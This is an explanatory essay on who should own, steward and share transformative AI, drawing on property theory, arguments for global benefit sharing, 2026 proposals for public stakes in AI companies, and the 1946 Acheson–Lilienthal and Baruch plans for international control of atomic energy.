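# Stewardship and ownership of transformative AI: sharing its benefits and limiting its deployment

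## What it means to own, steward or share an AI technology

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A few companies now build the most capable AI systems, decide who may use them and collect the revenue. Governments, researchers and some of these companies have proposed other arrangements. Under some, a developer would hold its system but owe duties to the public. Under others, several states would control the technology jointly, or people outside the country where it was developed would receive part of the gains. Most of the proposals borrow from older law and practice on property, patents, nuclear technology, medicines and the seabed.

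In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare two life-saving inventions whose owners made opposite choices. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save many mothers and children in complicated births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, hiding it in bags and under surgical drapes when they operated. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice.

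In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish carmaker Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo patented the design and let other manufacturers use it without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh estimate that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Not all of those lives can be credited to the open patent, since rivals might otherwise have paid for a licence or designed around it, and later laws required them to fit belts anyway. The effect of withholding an invention is clearer with the forceps, because secrecy is the obvious reason they took about a century to spread.

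To see the difference, we can ask who owned the technology, who controlled its use, who received the benefits, and what limited deployment. These four questions apply equally to atomic energy, satellites, the seabed, medicines and AI models. The Chamberlens owned the obstetric forceps, decided when to use them and took the fees. Their secrecy limited deployment, and no patients but their own benefited. Volvo also owned its invention, through a patent on the three-point seat belt. But each carmaker decided whether to fit the belt, it could protect people in any make of car, and the patent did not limit deployment.

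### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Volvo gave up the rights to exclude others and collect royalties, but it remained an owner because it kept the other rights that make up ownership. In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed eleven "standard incidents" of ownership, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* explains in plain terms. They include the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it (decide who else may use it and how), take the income from it, consume or destroy it, and transfer it. They also include burdens, such as a ban on harmful use and the possible loss of the thing to creditors. Different people can hold these rights, so one person may take the income from a thing that another manages. For AI, the rights that matter most are those to use a system, exclude others from it, take its income, transfer it and manage it.

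*Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, a 1992 paper by the political scientists Schlager and Ostrom, divides the bundle of property rights in a way that shows who has power over whom, using fisheries as its main examples. An "authorized user" may enter a fishing ground and take fish but has no say over the rules. Alaskan salmon fishers, for example, may sell their permits, but a commission decides how many to issue and the fishers cannot change the system. A "claimant" may also make rules about the harvest. A "proprietor" may also decide who gets in, and only an "owner" can sell or lease these powers. The fishers' cooperative at the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon in Turkey is a proprietor because it patrols the boundary and chases off intruders but cannot sell its control of the lagoon.

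Most customers of AI companies are authorized users in this sense. A hospital that pays for a model can ask it questions and act on the answers, but the company can change the model, the price or the terms, or withdraw the service. A government that could veto a model's release would hold a management right without owning the model. If several states held such a right together, they would have multilateral control, which is binding joint authority over the use of a technology, whoever owns it.

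Schlager and Ostrom also found that proprietors often have enough reason to invest in a resource for the long term, even though they cannot sell it. This counts against the assumption that only full owners invest, though maintaining a fishery costs far less than training a leading AI model.

Some theorists reject the bundle description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised 2026) records the objection that property is a real relation between a person and a thing, and that treating it as a divisible bundle obscures its importance for a free society. Others keep the bundle but rank the rights in it, usually with the right to exclude at the top, or stress the owner's power to set the agenda for a resource. These disputes concern what property essentially is, but for AI the bundle remains the more useful description because different parties hold the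 parts. In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) observes that shares in a listed company may be widely spread while its managers and executives hold the real control, and that tax law already gives the state a right to some of the profits. He adds that state ownership would not necessarily put the public in charge either, since a small political elite could abuse it in an undemocratic state.

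### Stewardship, commons, common heritage and public goods

A steward controls and manages a thing under a duty to others, and so may not use it for the steward's benefit alone. Claassen (2025), in *A Fiduciary Theory of Property*, gives this idea a legal form based on the fiduciary, someone such as a trustee, doctor or lawyer who has discretion over the interests of a person vulnerable to their decisions. A fiduciary owes that person duties of loyalty (to act for their interests and avoid conflicts of interest) and care (not to be negligent). Claassen argues that owners owe such duties to non-owners whenever the terms of their dealings risk exploiting the non-owners. He acknowledges that fiduciary law does not recognise this extension, and that stewardship theories have been marginal in thinking about property, appearing mainly in religious and Indigenous traditions and in environmental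 ethics.

Dividing the bundle of ownership rights does not by itself make anyone a steward. A landlord and a tenant hold different rights in the same house, and each may exercise them selfishly. On Claassen's account, regulation does not make an owner a steward either, because a company can obey every safety rule and still act in its own interest wherever the rules leave it a choice. Claassen's steward keeps that discretion but must exercise it for somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word differently, for an owner so constrained by public agencies that he is merely a "steward of society's decisions". An AI company that calls itself a steward usually means it in Claassen's sense, so it is reasonable to ask who can enforce the duty. Claassen suggests courts and more democratic forms of ownership.

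A commons is a resource, such as a shared pasture, that a community governs so that all its members can use it. The rules keep access fair and prevent overuse, and typically no member can sell the resource. Schlager and Ostrom complain that scholars apply the term "common property" to things a government owns, things a community owns and things nobody owns. The difference matters in practice because the lagoon cooperative can turn boats away, whereas nobody has the authority to do so in waters without an owner. A commons also differs from collective property, such as a military base, where the community as a whole decides what to do with the resource. A government-owned AI laboratory would be collective property, and it would become a commons only if members of the public had a right to use its systems.

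The common heritage of mankind is a legal status under which no state or person may own or transfer a resource, and an international body manages it for the benefit of everyone. The main example is the deep seabed. People also use the phrase more loosely. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind, though no international body manages science in that way.

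"Public good" is a term from economics, and it describes how a thing behaves, whoever owns it. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use these two properties to sort goods into four types:

- private goods, which are rivalrous and excludable, such as an oil reserve
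- common goods, which are rivalrous but non-excludable, such as ocean fish
- club goods, which are non-rivalrous but excludable, such as a satellite network
- public goods, which are neither rivalrous nor excludable, such as a stable climate.

Markets tend to supply too little of a public good, because those who pay for it cannot charge the others who benefit. Blomquist and colleagues think this may happen with AI safety, where a company pays for precautions that benefit the whole world.

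### The system, the discovery and the money

Proposals to "share AI" may refer to sharing the AI system itself, AI-enabled discoveries (results found wholly or partly by an AI system, such as a molecule, a proof or a software flaw), or the money that systems and discoveries earn. Furendal points out that nobody can own AI in the broadest sense, since it is a set of mathematical and statistical methods, but a company can own a particular model and license it as it sees fit. The system, the discovery and the money can also have different owners. A company may own a model while a customer patents a molecule that the model proposed and the company's shareholders receive the profit from the customer's subscription. A rule about one of the three does not automatically cover the others. For example, publishing a proof does not release the model that found it, and taxing the developer's profits does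 not give anyone access to the model or its discoveries.

The objects also differ in how easily they can spread. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests.

| | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? |
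|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No. A copy costs very little, though running it takes chips and power | Yes, while they stay secret. After publication or theft, hardly at all |
| Hosted access | Somewhat. Each request occupies computing capacity, which can run short | Yes. The developer can refuse a customer or cut one off |
| Published proof | No | No |
| Patented molecule | The formula: no. Each dose: yes | From making, using or selling it, where and while the patent is in force. Anyone may read the patent |
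| Unpatched software flaw | Knowledge of it does not run out, but an attack may expose the flaw and prompt a repair | Only by silence, and someone else may find the same flaw |

Only the published proof among these is a public good without qualification. Secret weights are a club good. Releasing them makes them close to a public good, and the developer cannot undo the release. Governments can also restrict access. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of restrictions on international technology transfer, which exclude whole countries from systems that might otherwise have reached them. The software flaw fits none of the four types well. Its value to an attacker depends on the people who could repair it not knowing about it, so it matters a great deal whether the software's maker learns of it first.

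### Patents, trade secrets and licences

The usual reason for excluding others from using a formula or a set of model weights is to protect the inventor's return, since a rival who can freely copy a costly invention can undercut the firm that paid for it. Scarcity cannot be the reason if one person's use leaves no less for others. The law offers two main ways to exclude others and one way to give them access on certain terms.

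A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the application date. In return, the inventor must publish how the invention works. A patent applies only in the territory for which it was granted.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Protection has no fixed term and does not require publication. The law protects the secret against theft and breach of confidence, but a competitor who discovers it independently may use it. The Chamberlens' advantage would have ended this way under modern law too. Developers of closed models protect their weights and training methods largely as trade secrets.

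A licence is permission to do something that the rights holder could otherwise forbid. The holder keeps ownership and can attach conditions, such as a fee, a territory or a ban on certain uses. Volvo in effect gave the whole car industry a free licence to use its three-point seat belt. A developer of hosted AI grants each customer a much narrower licence and can end it. A developer who publishes a model's weights may attach a licence to them, but has little practical means of stopping a user who ignores it.

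### What can be shared, and the risk in sharing it

Benefit sharing means deliberate measures that give people or states outside the developing firm or country a part of a technology's gains. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, identify three things that a company or state could share, which correspond roughly to stages in the production of AI:

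- **Development resources:** computing power, data, technical talent and information about how to train models.
- **Access to finished systems:** applications, interfaces through which other software can call a model, and models that anyone may download.
- **Financial proceeds:** cash transfers, shares in AI companies or payments from an international fund, for instance.

Different ways of sharing an AI technology transfer different rights of ownership. Sharing proceeds gives recipients some of the income. Hosted access gives them a right to use the system, which the developer can revoke, while downloadable weights give them possession of the model. Sharing development resources may let them build and own their own system.

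Sharing AI is difficult because it is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves both protection and attack. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Wider sharing therefore spreads the means of harm along with the benefit. Dennis and colleagues describe the likelihood of the gravest misuse, such as help with biological weapons, as contentious but worrying, and they accept that the potential harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing. They add that under some forms of access, nobody can recall a capability once it is widely distributed, even if a safety problem comes to light. More developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure on each to cut short its safety testing. Volvo had no need to ask who might copy its seat belt, because a seat belt is of no use to an attacker.

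Sharing money avoids most of the problem, although recipients could spend it on computing power. Sharing only safety research avoids less of the problem than it might seem to, because some safety work also advances capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues note. For dual-use technology, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh propose restricting the knowledge where necessary and delivering the benefit through tools and services instead. One way to do this is structured access, in which people use a model through a service that its developer controls, without having the weights. The developer can then watch for misuse and withdraw access. But it can also withdraw access for other reasons, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that depends on a foreign system for its public services would be open to threats from whoever can switch it off.

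Withdrawing access after misuse also requires somebody to notice the misuse. Oversight capacity is the amount of AI activity that people and their tools can check and correct to a stated standard in a given time. If a team can properly review 200 changes to a hospital's software a day and its AI agents produce 2,000, the other 1,800 go into use unchecked, wait, or receive a review below the standard. A deployment limit, which is a rule restricting who may use a system, for what, or at what scale, could hold the agents to 200 changes a day until the team has more reviewers or better tools. Such a limit would protect patients, unlike the Chamberlens' restriction on the use of forceps, which protected their own income.

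## Who has a claim to the benefits of advanced technology

If the Chamberlens wronged the mothers who died for lack of forceps, those mothers must have had some claim to benefit from an invention that belonged to somebody else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that advanced technologies belong to the world, in the sense that every person has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use. They call this the Central Claim, and define an advanced technology as one that profoundly changes many parts of life and could create enormous value. They expect AI to qualify but allow that it may not. Both work at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, and say the paper gives their own views, not necessarily the company's.

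People who contributed nothing to advanced technology still have a claim to its benefits. They must actually benefit, so a free chatbot is not enough for the two billion people without Internet access unless the gains reach them some other way, perhaps through a clinic or a government. Shares need not be equal, and stronger reasons can override the claim in a particular case. The claim is only moral, whereas treaty law makes the deep seabed common heritage.

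### The right to science

International human rights documents already contain something close to the Central Claim. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought economic development required access to science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) repeated the right and required states to take steps towards developing and spreading science.

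Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors in their scientific, literary or artistic work. The drafters therefore did not expect inventors to give everything away, but they did not say how much inventors should receive. A patient seeking a cheaper medicine and the company or person holding its patent may both rely on Article 27. The patent holder's case is weaker if the holder is a company, because the article protects a work's author, and a company that employs the inventor is not obviously the author.

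### Need, beneficence and the luck of birth

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for the Central Claim and do not think that any of them settles the matter alone. Their human rights argument is that people have rights to adequate food, health, education and shelter, and that sometimes a particular technology is the only way to secure them, as with a drug during an epidemic or a phone network after a natural disaster. In those cases, the urgency of the need overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would also include cases where there are other ways to help, such as aid or institutional reform, but the technology is the best feasible one, because donors attach conditions to aid and reform can take decades.

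Proponents of the human rights argument concede that it has limits. Most ordinary uses of AI may not yet be necessary to fulfil anyone's human rights. On one common view, the duty to fulfil those rights falls first on states, and on a technology's developer only when states fail. The argument also gives no further claim to people who already have what a minimally decent life requires, though that threshold can rise because better medicine changes what counts as a decent minimum of health.

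Beneficence, the duty to do good for others, has no such limit and applies to any benefit a technology can bring. Its most demanding form, act consequentialism, requires everyone to always do whatever has the best results overall. Many philosophers reject that as asking too much, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh instead use a milder principle, that we ought to achieve something extraordinarily good if we can do so with little sacrifice.

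Volvo could share the three-point seat belt at little cost, since it had already done the design work and a free licence cost it only the royalties. It is less clear that AI developers can do the same, because their systems cost so much to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge the cost against the possible gain to the whole world, and that it is small by that measure. They admit that some moral theories count the absolute cost to the giver, whatever the gain. Their answer also works better for publishing a finished proof, which costs its owner very little, than for offering free use of a hosted model, where somebody has to pay for every answer.

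The argument from contingencies of birth rests on the intuition that it is unfair for people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Access to major technologies strongly affects how rich a country becomes, so sharing them is one way to make life chances fairer. The argument does not depend on who caused the inequality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that many people who find the situation unfair still doubt that unfairness alone creates a duty to remedy it, especially one that others may enforce. They also say that the argument applies to everyone, but it gives a child born into poverty a much stronger claim than one born into a rich family.

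Their argument from global economic institutions does assign responsibility for the inequality. Principles of justice apply within a country partly because its institutions organise cooperation, enforce rules and shape people's lives without their consent. The world economy does the same through trade rules, sanctions and capital markets, so it too should meet some standard of justice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think it falls far short, pointing to trade rules that shelter industries in rich countries and to the 150 million children whose growth has been stunted by hunger. Those who profit from the system, including technology developers, share the duty to fix it.

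Theorists disagree about how much global justice requires, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the duty may fall first on wealthy states. They reply that the present economy fails even modest standards, and that others with the power to help should act when states do nothing. Unlike the argument from birth, this argument would be weaker if governments reformed the trade rules.

### The global tree of knowledge

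The remaining argument is that developers who have drawn heavily on shared knowledge should give something back. Every invention builds on earlier knowledge, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge. AI, for example, relies on binary logic that goes back to the mathematicians Leibniz and Boole. Generations have kept up the practice of science for the common benefit, under a norm that whoever draws on this knowledge should add to it. Publishing research may not be enough, and developers may also need to put some of their returns into the education and health of people who will carry on the practice.

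People alive today also contribute. Miners dig the minerals for computer hardware, teachers train the engineers, and taxpayers fund universities and power grids. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that all of them should get a fair return, and they doubt that wages and company taxes already provide it.

However, a fisher on a remote island or a young child may have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that a claim based on contribution may then not extend to everyone, unless humanity also owns the earth's natural resources in common, as Thomas Paine argued in 1797. If it does not, they argue that spreading the benefits to all is still the best way to repay the debt, because nobody can measure each person's contribution. This is a sensible way to repay people who cannot be identified, but it does not show that someone who contributed nothing is owed a share.

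In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest American AI companies and place the shares in a public fund. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, he reasoned that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the wealth it generates must benefit humanity. But the fund would pay dividends to American citizens, while the books, code and conversations he had in mind come from all over the world, so by his reasoning the bill would share the wealth with too few people.

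### Nozick's objection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known reason to doubt that inherited knowledge creates a debt. He was arguing against the principle of fairness, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out in 1955. Hart held that when people restrict their own liberty for a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint in return.

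Nozick imagines a neighbourhood where residents set up a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to run the broadcasts. One resident has sometimes listened and enjoyed them. Nozick thinks this resident need not take a turn, since the others started the scheme on their own initiative and the resident might gladly give up a year of broadcasts to keep the day. Similarly, someone who throws books into people's houses cannot then demand payment for them. Nozick concludes that we owe no "general floating debt" to society for the language and institutions that earlier generations left us.

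Nozick denies that the resident has any duty to take a turn, and raises enforcement as a further problem. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh read his argument as an objection only to enforcement, which would allow for a duty of fairness that nobody may enforce.

Their stronger reply is that the resident receives the benefit passively, since the broadcasts reach the house whether or not anyone there wants them, whereas an AI developer chooses to collect public knowledge on an industrial scale, trains a model on it and sells the result. Defenders of the fairness principle had drawn a similar line before, as Taylor (2021) explains in *Political Obligations and Public Goods*. Some, including the philosopher John Rawls, hold that people owe a contribution only for benefits they have voluntarily accepted. On this view, a television viewer may owe something towards the station because they have to tune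 in, but a neighbour who merely overhears a loudspeaker owes nothing.

Taylor points out that this condition cannot explain why ordinary citizens should pay for scientific knowledge, because they never chose to receive it. AI developers did choose to, so they could owe something even if the condition applies. Taylor thinks the condition is unnecessary if people pay for such goods in proportion to what they gain. By that rule, a company built on public knowledge would owe far more than someone who reads an occasional article.

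Active use answers only part of Nozick's objection, because he also relied on the absence of any prior agreement. Someone who publishes research without conditions has made a gift, and a reader who works hard on it and grows rich does not obviously owe the giver a share. If the work came with conditions, as copyrighted work does, the debt is to particular people and a licence can settle it. Nozick would add that miners and teachers have already been paid for their contributions, since he thought free markets pay people roughly what their work adds to the product. He also doubted that contributions to a joint product are inseparable, because employers could not then know whom to reward. This argument is more convincing for a chip designer than for the schoolteacher who taught that designer twenty years earlier.

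The tree of knowledge therefore gives developers a good moral reason to support the research and education they draw on, but it is a much weaker basis for a debt that everyone in the world could enforce. The human rights argument does not depend on a debt, since patients in an epidemic need the drug whether or not they helped to create it. Nozick would not have let a state act on that argument either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later wrote that society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights (rights against interference). Any sharing beyond that would have to be voluntary.

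### A claim to benefit and a right to govern

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish a claim to benefit from a technology from a right to a say in how it is run. A child with a trust fund, for example, has a claim to benefit from the money but no say in how the trustees invest it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably also have a right to a say in running many advanced technologies, but the Central Claim does not include one. Taxes on AI profits, cheap or free access, or even an ordinary market with low enough prices could satisfy the Central Claim. In principle, a single company could satisfy it while making every decision about the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention, but do not develop, an argument that comes closer to a case for shared control: wide access to a technology may stop its holders from imposing their will on everyone else.

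Proposals in 2026 for the public to own part of the AI companies differ on whether the public would get control as well as income. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that the fund in Sanders's bill would pay dividends and have voting rights and board seats, giving the public both. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes small non-voting stakes for governments in companies that benefit from public contracts or computing power. The returns could pay for retraining workers or for AI access in schools, and the companies' managers would keep all their authority. A government veto over the release of new models would give the public control but no income.

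Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that US officials held preliminary talks with AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, and that President Trump spoke warmly of "a partnership with the American public". It remained unclear how the government would use its influence as a shareholder. The government had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

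### Furendal's case for collective ownership

Furendal asks when a share of the benefits is not enough and the public should own the technology or the companies. He begins with the people who contributed training data. Some are easy to identify, such as the digital artist Greg Rutkowski, whose style image generators often imitated, and a licence fee could compensate them. But one person's data are usually worth very little, and users who sell theirs typically earn between $5 and $15 a month. Many people also agreed to terms of service before training data was widely known. Contributors to the programming forum Stack Overflow found that the company could sell their answers to AI developers under a clause they had accepted years earlier.

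Furendal therefore treats the data as a digital commons that companies have enclosed, much as landowners once fenced off common land. He argues that everyone who shared in the commons deserves compensation, including people who wrote none of the text. But he accepts that the compensation could come from a basic income, or from a capital grant like the one Paine wanted to pay everyone at 21, while the companies remained privately owned.

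A better reason to change ownership is that automation may weaken governments' ability to redistribute income. Welfare states depend heavily on income tax, and neither machines nor the workers they replace pay it. Governments could tax capital instead, but many people see such taxes as taking what belongs to someone else. A citizens' fund that held shares in AI companies might avoid that objection, because its payments would be dividends to part-owners. Furendal says that which approach would work better is an empirical question. He has little faith in companies' pledges to give away part of any future windfall.

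His other two arguments concern democracy. Voters can influence AI through regulation, but they do not choose the executives who decide what to build. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing economic enterprises. On that view, the public should have representatives on company boards or own some AI companies outright. This argument would apply to any large industry, but Furendal's last one is more specific to AI. If a few developers become rich enough to shape legislation, or to make governments afraid of losing their investment, they could undermine the taxes and regulations meant to restrain them. Redistributing some of their income would not remove that power.

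Furendal finds collective ownership most compelling on this ground. The argument's scope depends on how powerful the companies become, and stronger competition law might deal with the problem before public ownership became necessary. Public ownership would also be national in practice. Furendal notes that nationalising Silicon Valley's largest companies might empower Americans but would leave most of the world with no influence. The Central Claim covers all of humanity, so satisfying it would still require some way to share the benefits abroad.

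### The case for private ownership

Defenders of private ownership often begin with the argument, in the tradition of the philosopher John Locke, that people come to own what they have mixed their labour with. AI developers do put a great deal of work into cleaning data and refining models. Furendal offers a good comparison in support of his critics. A company that builds a hydroelectric plant on a stream owns the electricity, but the water flows on for anyone else who wants to build one. Training a model on public text likewise leaves the text available to others.

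He answers that the first companies had a uniquely easy opportunity, because AI-generated material is now filling the Internet and models trained on it may get worse. Leading models have improved greatly since he wrote this in 2024, so a shortage of human text has been less of an obstacle than he feared. The comparison with the stream is still fairly apt.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh question whether labour gives people ownership of what they create. A person's right to their own body restricts others very little, but ownership of an invention requires everyone else to refrain from using it. They find it hard to see how one party's work could impose that duty on people who have claims of their own or who helped to produce the result. Luck also plays a part in discovery, as it did when penicillin turned up in a stray Petri dish. They agree that developers can deserve a larger return for their effort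 and large contributions, but reject the idea that this gives them a moral right to the exclusive benefit.

Nozick defended property on the grounds that people are entitled to whatever they acquire through voluntary exchange, whether or not they deserve it. He also thought that inventors usually give others more than they get back. He therefore deeply distrusted anyone who restricted voluntary cooperation in the name of fairness.

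A more practical defence appeals to incentives. Furendal cites estimates that Google spent about $900 to train its first Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and about $190 million to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Few investors would risk that much without expecting a return, and nobody benefits from a model that is never built. Partly for this reason, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want inventors to have a fair return. Furendal replies that private research depends on publicly funded science, and that a large international project could attract engineers who care about more than salary. Governments could also offer prizes for particular innovations and make the resulting models free to all. However, prizes work best when the government can specify in advance what it wants, and few people foresaw what language models would be able to do. The incentive argument justifies only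 the return needed to get the next system built, and nobody can say exactly how large that is.

Private ownership may also protect people from the state. Liberals have traditionally wanted to separate political from economic power so that a government cannot control how people make their living. A government that owned the leading AI systems could deny its critics access to them or use the systems to watch those critics. Dolan mentions the milder worries that state ownership would politicise the governance of AI, deter private investors and expose taxpayers to losses.

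But private ownership disperses power only if there are many owners with real influence. Furendal notes that Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. Some developers have adopted corporate forms meant to bind them to a public mission, which limits their owners without putting the state in charge. Non-voting public stakes also keep politicians out of management, but they would give the regulator a financial interest in the company it regulates, as Daily Maverick observes of government shareholdings generally.

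## Atomic energy: international ownership proposed and abandoned

Nationalising an AI company would transfer it from private owners to one government. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed going further with atomic energy. An international body would own the uranium, run the most dangerous plants and license everybody else. The proposal failed within a year, and governments later settled for a weaker arrangement, in which countries keep their own nuclear plants and let international inspectors check them.

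### Why inspection alone would fail

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the job to five consultants. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority and chaired the group. Their plan is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

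In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously after seven weeks that a promise by nations not to build bombs, checked by inspectors, could not work by itself. The consultants had begun with that idea, which most people held at the time.

One reason was technical. A reactor that produces heat for a power station can also produce plutonium for a bomb, and most of the steps from the mine onwards are the same for both purposes, so inspectors would have to find out what the operators intended to do with their product. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, which separates out the kind of uranium that bombs need, would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check the instruments and accounts, question staff of every rank, and track where scientists worked.

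The consultants also doubted that capable people would want to be inspectors, since the work offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Foreigners asking questions in mines and factories would cause resentment, in America as much as anywhere. Each visit would also challenge the host country's good faith, and suspicion between countries was a reason to start a secret programme.

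### Dangerous and safe activities

Barnard and colleagues proposed to make the inspectors' task easier by giving an international agency the sole legal right to mine uranium. Any other uranium mine would then be a violation, so inspectors would have to find it but would not have to prove what its owner planned to do with the ore.

This works only because uranium is so hard to replace. It is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium, the nearest alternative, needs uranium to get started. Rich deposits also occur only in particular geological conditions, which limits the area to watch. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares nuclear technology with AI and notes that the nuclear supply chain appears easier to control without disrupting much of industry.

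The consultants did not want the agency to control everything. In the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they warned that the disadvantages of a total monopoly would be so great that they might make international control unachievable. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve with small alterations, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon.

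| Dangerous: for the international agency only | Safe: open to nations and companies, with licences where needed |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry |
| Enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235) | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Running power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
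| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

"Denatured" fuel contains an added substance meant to make it unsuitable for a bomb, and the consultants expected the substance to be difficult to remove. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing does not make material unusable for weapons, although people then believed it could. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium does help, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it again, but no comparably reliable method exists for plutonium. Some of the power reactors on the safe list should therefore have been on the dangerous one.

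The consultants expected to get some of this wrong, so they wanted the agency to do its own research, including on explosives, and be the first to know when the line between safe and dangerous had to move. They also calculated that for each kilowatt from a safe reactor, the agency's dangerous plants would have to generate about one kilowatt while making the reactor's fuel, so the agency would have produced about half of the world's atomic power.

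### An international owner with duties to all

The consultants called the agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's useful uranium and thorium, or control them through leases, and would build and run the dangerous plants. It would keep ownership of the fuel it leased to countries for their own reactors. The fuel leases would give its staff the right to enter those reactors, and the consultants hoped that engineers visiting to give technical advice could do much of the inspecting. If the Authority suspected a secret plant elsewhere, it might have to persuade an international court to request access.

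In terms of property rights, countries would have had a right to use the fuel, while the Authority kept the rights to manage it and exclude others. The Authority would also have been a steward, since its charter would have required it to promote peaceful uses, protect every country's security and share costs and benefits fairly. A United Nations body such as the Security Council would have overseen it. The consultants left several difficult questions to negotiators, including how to compensate the owners of uranium deposits, which mines to operate and who should get the electricity.

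No guard the United Nations could provide would stop a large country from seizing the Authority's plants on its territory. Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized its share, others would have similar ones. Spreading them would have reassured countries that feared an American monopoly, but it would also have put plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none.

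The United States would have had to share its knowledge and eventually give up its bombs, though in stages and without stopping production at the start. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might help a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb finish up to a year sooner.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because conservatives in Congress found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and made his own changes to the plan.

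Most importantly, on 14 June 1946 Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, called for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. He argued that there would be no time to debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls and penalties were working.

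Baruch also asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, whereas the consultants had preferred ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as leaving mining and refining to private industry. Baruch's speech is less definite, since it made the form of control depend on the type of deposit. It also still required the Authority to own the plutonium and enriched uranium that the dangerous plants produced.

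According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) cabled home that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had supported the American approach at the commission's next meeting, on 19 June. There, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty under which countries would stop making atomic weapons and destroy all their stocks within three months. A committee would consider how to police the ban. Each country would set its own penalties, and the veto would remain.

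The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a uranium survey while the Americans still had a stockpile. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves, and that Baruch was asking it to show both at once. This criticism was fair, but it also applies to the consultants, who had made control of raw materials the Authority's first task.

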